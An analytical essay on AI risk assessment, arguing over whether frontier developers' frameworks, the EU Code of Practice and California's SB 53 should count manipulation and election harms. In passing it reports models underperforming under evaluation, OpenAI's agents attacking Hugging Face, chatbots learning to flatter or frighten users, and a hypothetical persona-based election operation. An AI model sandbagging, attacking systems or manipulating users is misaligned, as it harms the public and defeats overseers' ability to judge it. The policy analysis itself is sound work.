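# Counting real-world and socio-political harms in AI risk assessment

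## What AI risk assessment covers and what laboratory tests leave out

AI risk assessment means identifying the harms an AI model could cause, estimating how probable and severe they are, and deciding whether they are acceptable. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a release, the developer follows its own published safety framework and, in Europe, a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Under both, it relies heavily on tests that its staff or outside evaluators run under controlled conditions. These tests barely capture socio-political harms, which are damage to public debate, elections, courts, administration or other shared institutions, beyond the injury to any one user. People in the field disagree on whether a safety assessment should count such damage.

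### Risk, and how assessors judge it

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses this definition, taken from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, rather than the looser one in ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations that defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on objectives, including gains. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing €10 million gives an expected loss of €10,000 a year. A certain loss of €10,000 every year has the same expected value, though the difference would matter to most people.

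An assessor usually starts by deciding what the assessment covers and how much risk would be acceptable. The assessor then looks for possible harms and their sources, analyzes how each harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. If the estimated risk is above the acceptable level, the developer adds safeguards and the assessment starts again.

Older industries can put numbers on the acceptable level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

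Frontier AI mostly lacks such figures. Developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance, say at breaking into computer networks, at which they promise extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a stand-in for risk. Reaching such a threshold indicates that harm is possible, but the threshold often leaves out everything outside the model that affects whether harm happens, including who wants to use the model to cause it.

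Many developers also assess marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what would happen anyway with existing tools. This is reasonable, since it would be odd to blame a chatbot for a harm that a search engine already makes easy. But the result depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. Some compare their model with human performance, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release only has to be about as risky as the last, the total risk can rise without any single assessment showing it.

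### What testers control

A laboratory evaluation is a test of a model, with or without human participants, under conditions the tester controls. The most common form is the benchmark, in which the tester gives the model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. In red teaming, people try to provoke harmful output. Testers may also give the model a practical task and record how often it succeeds, or ask volunteers for their opinion on a topic before and after they talk with the model.

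To control a laboratory test, the tester has to fix or leave out much of what determines whether harm follows. The tester supplies the request, so nobody in the test needs a motive. The model reaches only the people the tester recruits, usually for a short time. Nobody outside the test responds, whether a bank, a newspaper, a rival campaign or a court.

Laboratory tests give little information about motive. Ziosi and colleagues describe a criminal group with moderate resources that uses AI to harvest the email addresses of small and medium-sized firms, write ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and compose convincing phishing messages. A tester can score the model on each of these tasks. Whether such groups will use the model depends on the misuse incentive, which is what an actor expects to gain from a harmful use, minus its cost and the expected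 penalty. The number of successful attacks in a year equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Test scores mainly help estimate that share and give little information about the number of attempts, except that cheaper attacks may tempt more people.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes effects that are too small to find in individual interactions and stand out only at the level of a whole society. Harmful manipulation, which means changing people's beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or impairing their reasoning rather than by giving them reasons and evidence, could have such effects. In an invented example, a popular chatbot plays on its users' fears whenever they ask about an election, and this changes the vote of one user in a thousand. With 100 million users, that is 100,000 votes. In a trial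 with 1,000 people talking to the chatbot and 1,000 in a comparison group, chance alone would typically make the two groups differ by about two percentage points if voters divide about evenly, which is more than twenty times the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need almost four million people in each group.

A model's output can mislead institutions even when the person using the model comes to no harm. Weidinger and colleagues mention an AI-generated image that spread widely on Twitter and led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon that had not happened. The US stock market briefly fell. A tester could have established beforehand that an image generator draws convincing explosions, but not whether editors would run the picture or traders would act on it, because that depended on the habits of newsrooms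 and markets.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that adds this missing context in stages. They based it on a principle from system safety engineering that checking each component separately does not establish that the whole is safe, especially when people and software interact freely.

Their scheme has three layers, and they use misinformation as an example for each. At the capability layer, the evaluator examines the model and its technical parts and measures how often it produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator asks whether the people who use the model believe those statements and whether labelling synthetic content helps. At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator looks at society, the economy or the natural environment, and asks whether false output erodes public knowledge or trust in shared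 media. The answer depends partly on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative sources exist. A model with a high error rate might do less damage than a more accurate one if its users check what it tells them and the other model's users have stopped checking.

Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and the layers overlap. Red teaming tests a capability, but the effort it takes is also information about human interaction. Misuse incentives are the hardest to fit into this scheme. Work on human interaction can show how easy it is to turn a model to malicious ends, which is part of the effort an attacker has to weigh, but it doesn't cover the expected gain or the expected penalty.

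Weidinger and Isaac (2023) argue in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that model developers are well placed to test capabilities, application developers and public authorities to study use, and broader public stakeholders to assess effects on society. This division is sensible but awkward, because the model developer decides on the release while others are well placed to assess the model's use and its effects on society.

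Of the existing evaluations counted in the same post, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The count ran to October 2023 and included only methods already applied to a generative AI system. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, then searched more systematically, covering more than 200 evaluations up to December 2023. They found the same imbalance, though it was milder for socioeconomic and environmental harms. These figures are now out of date. They also count published methods, which shows where researchers had put their effort but not how much anyone knew, since one careful study of an election could teach an assessor more than fifty benchmarks could.

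In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources from after release, most of them by third parties. They scored the reporting on social impacts from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result and put it in context). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling, since third-party papers had to contain an evaluation to be included, while developers' release reports did not. Sampling less easily explains why developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs declined over time, including across successive models from the same company. In one of ten interviews, a developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation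 forces us".

However, the study does not update the 2023 percentages. Reuel and colleagues covered only seven topics that an evaluator can examine without knowing how people will use the model, including bias, privacy and energy use. They excluded effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, so their count leaves out almost all socio-political harms. Research on AI agents for social good also includes little work in the field. Among the papers in *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), 36 are conceptual, 30 use simulations, 12 use offline benchmarks, 11 report a user study and 5 report a field study.

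The capability layer also has gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares 194,955 benchmark questions with the systemic risks in the EU's AI Act. These are risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. None of the questions concerns self-replication or evasion of human oversight.

### From a test result to a harm

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as whether a causal relationship still holds when the persons, settings, treatments and outcomes change. Any of these changes could undermine the results of an AI trial. The volunteers are often a convenience sample from rich Western countries, the tasks can be short and artificial, and the model may have changed by the time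 anyone reads the results. A single study therefore provides evidence about one combination of people, tasks and model, but does not establish the general effect of AI.

Open-ended conversation is also hard to test because what a user types next depends on the model's last answer, the interface and the user's purposes. A tester can always write down a probability distribution over possible inputs, but *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that future conversations might not follow it, so the tester must explain which population the test represents and why that population is the right one.

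There is fairly good evidence that test results can differ from what happens in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers, across more than 300,000 real interactions. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) draws on 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, where systems that did well on standard benchmarks often failed to be reliably useful. In those 28 cases it was mostly benefits that fell short of test results, but harms can fall short too. A model may help a student in a laboratory exercise much more than it would help a criminal who already has better tools. Volunteers who are paid to read a chatbot's political messages may give them more attention than voters would. An assessor who doubts a test's external validity should therefore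 widen the estimate of harm in both directions.

Long-term use is especially hard to reproduce in a laboratory test. Several widely reported harms developed over many interactions rather than through any single response, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His conversations with ChatGPT, spread over months and many separate chats, contained harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide by the model. A tester who scores one reply at a time may catch a bad reply but cannot detect harm that builds up across conversations.

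Ziosi and colleagues state plainly that evaluations alone cannot express risk. Real tasks have vague aims and outcomes that are hard to score. Most tests examine one model by itself, and few include representative numbers of human participants. Realistic tests are slow and costly, and in areas related to national security, running them may itself create risks. Developers also have little guidance on how to use a test score in a wider model of risk. The paper lists the inference from tests to real-world impact as a problem that lacks scientific consensus, distinct from problems where the right practice is known but companies fail to follow it, and proposes no solution.

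Laboratory tests still have advantages. Testers can run them before release, other people can repeat them, and controlled conditions let testers attribute a result to the model. A clear negative result can nearly settle a question. If a model cannot help with ransomware at all, the motives of ransomware gangs hardly matter to its assessment. But testers can conclude that a model lacks an ability only if they tried hard enough to draw it out. They may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have, and in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

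### Harms without a test result

Assessors will have no laboratory result for many socio-political harms, but they can use other kinds of evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the downstream consequences of AI as diffuse, systemic and hard to characterise with high confidence. It also lists ways to study them, including field tests, usage data, trend analysis and forecasting, and compares field tests to drug trials, which start with small controlled groups and then widen. A court can count the filings it receives, and pollsters can track trust in the news. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that, before release, forecasts and the record of comparable technologies can give a first indication. Such evidence is usually less certain than a benchmark score, but it bears more directly on the harm.

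Some harms may be hard to quantify in any setting. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and damage to human rights as examples. Risk management standards allow assessors to describe a risk in words, and a numerical score can suggest more precision than anyone has.

A harm can be likely even if no test for it exists. Rauh and colleagues found no tool for checking whether generative audio systems produce worse output in some voices and dialects, although researchers had documented such disparities well in speech recognition. The gap did not reflect a view that the harm was improbable. A missing test is not evidence of danger either, and anyone who fears an untested harm still has to explain how it would come about. Sometimes developers choose to leave a gap. Reuel and colleagues attribute thin reporting on privacy to a lack of reliable methods, but they find no such reason for the decline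 in reporting on environmental impact, which developers had covered fairly consistently in earlier years.

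## Deciding which harms to count

An assessor has to decide which harms to include before estimating any of them. A harm the assessor leaves out has no effect on the release decision, however large it later turns out to be. Developers and lawmakers have chosen differently, and they disagree most about whether to include a model's ability to change what people believe.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a beta in December 2023. It tracked four kinds of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, no longer tracks persuasion. The company now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

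Once OpenAI tracks a capability, it tests each new frontier model for it. The company promises not to release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For models that reach Critical, the next level up, it also promises such safeguards during development.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI doesn't assess persuasion against each criterion, but it is fairly easy to see which ones persuasion might fail.

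A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm. Persuasion probably meets this standard. For example, a group opposed to vaccination could use a model to talk individually with millions of parents during an epidemic, which could lower vaccination rates and lead to the deaths of thousands of children. Any of these steps might not happen, but none is far-fetched.

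A risk is measurable if evaluators can build capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm. Researchers can measure persuasion in a trial, but the score probably does not closely track the harm, which also depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach. Persuasion may well not be measurable in this sense.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The vaccination example would qualify, but a manipulated election might not, because the definition doesn't count damage to an institution in itself. If a party wins by deceiving voters and then governs badly, nobody has died as a direct result, and economists would struggle to estimate the economic losses from the deception.

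OpenAI counts a risk as net new if nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. The outcome includes its scale, its cost and the actor behind it, so persuasion can sometimes count as net new even though propaganda is very old. Suppose a campaign wants a ten-minute personal conversation with each of ten million voters. That is about 1.7 million hours, which would cost about $33 million at $20 an hour. A major American party could pay human canvassers that much, so the outcome is not new for the party. A small extremist group could not, so the outcome would be new for the group if a model could hold the conversations for a hundredth of the price.

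Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. Opinions usually change slowly, and journalists, opponents and later elections can repair some of the damage, so persuasion often fails this test too. But voters cannot easily undo an election if the winner rewrites the electoral rules.

OpenAI seems to have been more lenient with other capabilities than with persuasion. It justifies tracking AI self-improvement by calling the risk "potentially irremediable" and its consequences "hard-to-predict", which would also fairly describe mass manipulation. Nuclear and radiological capabilities did not meet the criteria for tracking, and OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still kept them, but not persuasion, on a second list called Research Categories, which is for capabilities that could contribute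 to severe harm but need better tests or a clearer account of the threat.

This difference has a reasonable defence. A nuclear weapon plainly meets the severity figures, and a model could speed up AI research so much that oversight of every other risk falls behind. Persuasion does neither, or at least not so obviously. But the defence shows that OpenAI decided by severity, and was willing to relax the requirement of measurability when it thought the potential harm was severe enough.

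### What OpenAI does about persuasion instead

OpenAI gave two reasons for the removal. It believes that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion risks do not fit the framework's criteria, given its definition of severe harm. Since OpenAI wrote that definition, the second reason explains the decision but does little to justify it. However, OpenAI defends the high threshold by saying that it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

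That other work includes the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, under which the company prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also mentions limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI helps steer C2PA, an industry body that develops a standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and has supported state legislation on the subject in Florida and California.

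These measures deal with only parts of the problem. A ban on campaigning stops only customers who obey the rules, and investigators can usually close an account only after an operation has begun. Records of origin help to expose a forged video but don't stop a chatbot from talking someone out of voting in a private conversation. More importantly, OpenAI has not tied any of these measures to a level of persuasive ability at which it would hold back a model, as it would have done for a tracked category.

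Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He points to the Critical threshold in the first version, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. It is hard to see what response from society would withstand such a model, since it could also convince most legislators and journalists. He also complains that persuasion is no longer even a Research Category, and says including it was one of the best things about the original framework.

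Other reactions were milder. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, who thought OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach, and reported that several people had praised the clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments on testing fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose), but he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

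In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and includes under it influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to undermine democratic processes. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates probability and severity and sorts models into three tiers of capability, although most of the tiers for loss of control are provisional. It sets no tiers for manipulation, describes its approach to that risk as exploratory, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

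OpenAI now accepts manipulation as a category of systemic risk for legal purposes. This is a real change, but it probably has little practical effect on releases. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. That framework still omits persuasion.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework as well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the revision with Astra, a model then approaching the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The breach was an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans for monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment,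 but does not mention persuasion.

OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec around five values in late October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One is human agency, under which models should help users make their own decisions. This value is relevant to manipulation, but OpenAI admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

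### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the Critical Capability Levels in its safety framework. These levels play roughly the same role as OpenAI's thresholds. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which covers powerful models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

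This definition is narrow. "Misuse" implies that a person is using the model to cause harm, so the definition does not clearly cover a chatbot that manipulates its users because its training happened to reward long conversations. The change must also be systematic and substantial, which excludes an isolated case of bad advice. Finally, someone has to identify the high-stakes contexts beforehand, and these would presumably include elections but might not include a slow loss of trust in newspapers.

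In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory, though it had already run manipulation experiments with human participants. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in April and places harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement overall, but criticises its reliance on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

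OpenAI and Google DeepMind both call their work on manipulation exploratory, but only Google DeepMind has defined a capability level for it. Google DeepMind tests whether its models are approaching that level, while OpenAI relies mainly on detecting misuse after release.

### Europe's two lists

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes alongside major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. Providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in several rounds. During the drafting, the experts changed their minds about where social harms belonged.

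The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that even its unchanged parts might not be final. The risks it required every provider to assess included manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept manipulation on the mandatory list but moved discrimination to a list of further risks that providers might consider, along with other threats to fundamental rights and to society.

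In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They argued that the drafters were making the legislature's compulsory requirements voluntary. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) cites the Act's definition of systemic risk and Recital 110, which refers to democratic processes, discrimination and disinformation.

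The final text, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (July 2025), is a compromise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Appendix 1.4 names four risks that providers must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Appendix 1.1 describes broader types of risk, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The examples include harm to democratic processes and concentration of power.

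Providers must work through the broader types of risk and list the systemic risks their model could create. For each listed risk, they must then write scenarios of how it could happen and decide whether the risk is acceptable. This is stricter than the third draft, which let providers skip the exercise. But providers still judge which of the broader risks are systemic for their model. A company could probably comply without assessing damage to the courts, as long as it had considered the possibility and had grounds for setting it aside.

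### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes a much narrower view. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's compliance document under the Act, uses nearly the same figures.

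These figures are far lower than the thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework, so the Act covers much smaller disasters. It still leaves out nearly all socio-political harm. Suppose a model gives false answers about voting procedures and, over many separate conversations, keeps 200,000 people from voting. The Act would not count this harm, because nobody died, no property was damaged, and there was no single incident. Lowering the threshold to one death or one dollar would not bring it under the Act, because the Act's measures of harm do not include lost votes.

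A legislature may have good reasons for such a definition. Courts and companies can count deaths and property losses without first agreeing on what a healthy democracy looks like, and a law that applies to few cases is easier to enforce. But the statute does not require assessors to examine a model's effects on elections, so an assessor in California who does only what it requires has not shown that those effects are small.

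### The case for counting social harms

The argument for counting real-world and socio-political harms is that an assessment informs the decision whether to release a model, and a release brings about all of the model's effects, including those nobody tested for. The assessment should therefore inform a decision about total harm. A company can reasonably divide the work, as OpenAI does, by having one team assess catastrophic risks and others handle the rest, provided the other teams can also delay a release or change its terms. If they cannot, leaving a harm out of the assessment amounts to setting it at zero.

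The argument also requires that a harm can be large even if no laboratory can measure it. For example, the American presidential election of 2000 was decided by 537 votes in Florida, and an effect of that size is far too small for a trial to detect. But people can invent harms faster than assessors can study them, so an untested harm should count only if someone can describe a credible pathway to it.

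Finally, the developer's choices have to affect the harm, as they often do. A developer decides whether to release a model to everyone at once or to a small group, whether the model will pose as a human, how many accounts one customer can run, and whether the model remembers which arguments persuaded a user last time. If none of these choices affected the harm, an assessment could still help an electoral authority prepare, but the developer would have little use for it.

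If this is right, an assessment that ignores socio-political harms will sometimes mislead the people who rely on it. Critics usually argue that including these harms would make assessments worse in other ways, or that someone else should deal with them, but neither objection really contradicts this.

### Objections to counting them

An assessor who has little evidence about a harm should still estimate it, but with a wide range, because leaving it out treats it as zero. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable makes sense, since without a test it is hard to know when a model has become dangerous, and the discussion can turn into an exchange of intuitions. But OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, market analyses, expert consultation and monitoring of models already in use as sources for risk assessment, alongside model tests.

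Political bias is harder to deal with. People disagree about which political messages mislead, and the staff of a few technology companies don't represent any electorate. If they regard one party's claims as misinformation, they will count that party's successes as harm. An assessor can reduce the problem by defining harms by the methods used, not the message. Giving voters a false polling date, running networks of fake people and exploiting a user's panic are objectionable whoever does them. The assessor can also swap the parties in a scenario and see whether the verdict changes.

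Some bias will remain despite these precautions, because somebody still has to judge when an emotional appeal becomes manipulation. The best an assessor can do is publish that judgement so that people with different politics can challenge it. But leaving manipulation out of the assessment would also be biased, because it would favour whichever side is most willing to manipulate.

A related objection is that a company has no mandate to decide what is good for a country's democracy, even if its staff are perfectly fair. This seems right about some safeguards, since a company that blocks political speech based on its own assessment is using a power nobody gave it. The objection is less convincing against the assessment itself, because a company that releases a widely used model affects public life whether or not it studies those effects.

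Legislatures can also supply part of the mandate for counting these harms. European lawmakers included harm to democratic processes among the risks in the AI Act, so an assessor in Europe is applying a public list rather than their own. The Code returns some of that authority to providers by letting them judge which of the broader risks are systemic. Outside review of those judgements would help more than leaving the risks out.

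Another objection is that counting socio-political harms takes up attention, and OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives this some weight. To deal with cybersecurity risks, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and set up monitoring that took computing power equal to roughly 20% of the use being monitored. Managers dealing with problems like these have little time for a paper on public trust.

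Still, different people would do the work. Political scientists would study elections, and security engineers would build secure test environments. The two groups do compete for money and for senior managers' attention, and a list of thirty social harms would waste both. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the list short, but not much of a reason to leave social harms out entirely.

The remaining objection is that law and online platforms can handle these harms better than developers can. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most developed version in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether an output is dangerous depends largely on context that the model usually lacks. A phishing email may read just like an ordinary marketing email and be dangerous only because of its link or attachment.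 A model that refused to write anything similar would be useless for honest work. They conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, for example in email filters.

This supports OpenAI's claim that persuasion needs a response from society, and it is a good reason not to expect too much from training models to refuse. But it is not a reason to leave persuasion out of an assessment. If safety depends on context, assessors cannot call a model safe after examining only the model. They also have to find out whether the outside defences exist and how well they work. A risk that is acceptable in a country with a strong electoral commission might be unacceptable in one without.

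The outside defences also have gaps. A platform can find fake accounts that post in public, but it cannot see a private conversation between a chatbot and its user, and often only the developer has a record of it. Courts mostly act after the damage, and a foreign government may be beyond their reach. The assessor should therefore credit law and platforms with reducing the harm only as far as the evidence shows they do, and should still count the harm.

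### A short inclusion test

Together, these objections justify a strict test for inclusion. An assessor can ask four questions about a proposed harm:

- Can someone describe the steps from this model to the damage, including who would act and why?
- Would the damage be large and hard to reverse, whether in lives, in money or in the working of an institution?
- Would the model add to what people can already do with existing tools?
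- Could the developer or a public authority act differently because of the answer?

The assessor includes the harm if the answer to all four questions is yes and would still be yes with the political sides reversed. This rule keeps OpenAI's requirements that a harm be plausible and new, and widens OpenAI's idea of severity to include harm to institutions. It drops the requirement that a harm be measurable, because a harm can matter even when there is no test for it, though the assessor then has to estimate it differently.

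A covert election operation is a clear case for inclusion, whichever party it would help. Suppose a foreign government could use the model to run thousands of fake personas that befriend voters online for months and then, just before a close election, give them false reasons to stay at home. The government has an obvious motive. The operation could decide who governs, and the winner might take office before a court could establish what happened. Governments have run fake accounts for years, but long personal conversations with so many voters used to require a large staff. The developer can look for groups of accounts that behave alike, limit them and warn the electoral authorities.

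A flood of legal claims is a borderline case. Suppose the model lets people without lawyers write long, plausible claims in minutes. The steps leading to harm are easy to describe: filing becomes cheaper, more people file, and judges fall behind. But many of these people have good claims that they could not previously afford to bring, so part of the apparent harm is a benefit. The damage is also easier to reverse because a government can hire more judges or change its procedures. If existing models already write such claims well, a new one may add little to the problem. An assessor could reasonably count this harm where the courts are already close to their limits, and elsewhere only monitor the number of filings.

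The assessor should not count a change in public opinion as a harm if it comes from good arguments. Suppose many people ask the model about a carbon tax, it gives them accurate arguments on both sides, and support for the tax rises by three points. No institution has suffered, and people have changed their minds for reasons they can examine. Opponents of the tax may regret the rise, but its supporters would regret a fall just as much. If the model had instead given people false figures or played on their fears, that would be manipulation, and the assessor would have to go through the four questions again.

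## Describing how a harm would come about and who would have reason to cause it

Once a harm is on the list, the assessor has to describe its harm pathway, the chain of steps from a model's ability to the actual harm. If the assessor writes only that a model "could undermine democracy", colleagues have nothing to estimate or dispute.

### The links of a pathway

A chain of seven links describes most cases of misuse: an actor, a motive, access to the model, an action, other people's exposure to that action, their response, and the harm.

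In a hypothetical case, a town is about to vote on whether to allow a quarry, and the quarry company has promised a political consultant a $100,000 bonus if the vote passes. The consultant considers using a model to run 200 fake residents online. For two months, they would post in local groups, slander the quarry's opponents and share made-up test results for the town's water.

| Link | In the quarry case | Evidence that could support it | Can a laboratory supply it? |
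|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A consultant with a small budget | Past cases, interviews with investigators and election officials | No |
| Motive | A $100,000 bonus | Contracts, market prices, court records | No |
| Access | A model that will play the residents, and accounts to post from | Tests of the model's refusals, prices, the release plan | Partly |
| Action | Two months of posts and replies | Task tests, red teaming, reports of earlier misuse | Mostly |
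| Exposure | Residents read the posts | Platform data, surveys of where people get their news | No |
| Response | Some residents change their vote, while opponents and moderators react | Persuasion trials, studies of earlier campaigns | Partly |
| Harm | The town approves the quarry because of false information | Vote counts, polls, later inquiries | No |

A laboratory can supply most of the evidence on the action and some of the evidence on access and response, but other people often hold the rest. For example, a platform knows how many residents read the local groups, and election officials may remember what consultants tried last time. The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tells providers to gather this kind of information and suggests using incident databases, market analyses, expert interviews and community consultations.

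The response is usually the hardest link to support, because it includes everyone who might push back. A trial could show that made-up water test results persuade some readers to support the quarry. But in the town, the local newspaper might print the real results, the opponents would answer the slander, and a moderator might notice that 40 new members joined on the same day.

A written pathway also helps testers decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. The Code requires evaluators to be at least as good at this as the misuse actors in the scenario. If the actor is a consultant with an ordinary subscription, a tester can use the public product and some patient prompting. If the actor is an intelligence service, the tester should assume skilled engineers with plenty of computing power, who may retrain the model if they can get access to it. An assessor who leaves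 the actor vague can't tell whether a test was hard enough.

### What the European Code asks for

The Code requires only that the scenarios be ones in which a systemic risk might materialise. The provider decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are "appropriate". The provider then uses the scenarios to specify the pathways to harm, and estimates probability and severity. The estimate may be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

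The Code also lists possible sources of systemic risk, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, the number of users, the way the provider releases the model, and the vulnerability of the social environment. A European provider therefore has good reason to look beyond the model's capabilities. But the Code contains no example scenario to copy, and a thin paragraph on each risk might satisfy its wording.

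The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The pathway to harm differs between these targets. An operation against voters has to reach many people and may work on only a few, while one against a judge or a central banker has to work on a single person, who probably has advisers and some training in spotting deception. An assessor who writes only about elections will miss the pathway through individual decision-makers.

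At a meeting in March 2026, signatories of the Code sorted manipulation scenarios by whether people are exposed through a chatbot, a third-party application, an agent, or content that someone spreads. This division is sensible because the kind of exposure largely determines who has the evidence.

When a person talks to the developer's own chatbot, the developer can study the conversation. Harm in this setting may come from a model that has learned to flatter or frighten its users, without any malicious actor. When another company builds an application on the model, such as a companion for lonely people, that company writes the instructions and knows the customers, and the developer may see little more than traffic. An agent, a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, may write to people who never chose to deal with an AI and don't know they are dealing with one.

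Evidence is divided most awkwardly for disseminated content, because the developer may be able to see a user making the posts but not who reads them, while the platform can see the readers but often not where the posts came from. The quarry case belongs mainly in this group, though it would also involve agents if the consultant let the model run the accounts unattended. Sorting scenarios by exposure doesn't account for motive, so two in the same group can differ greatly in how likely anyone is to attempt them.

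### From a scenario to a number

A scenario does not include its own probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to add one, adapted from American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The exercise specifies the street corner, the hour, the 100 pounds of TNT and the wind direction, and each insurer has to estimate its likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs.

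Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write scenarios about AI in similar detail. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The underwriters would also follow real events and revise their estimates. The first team would combine the results, publish them with the scenario, and write another scenario.

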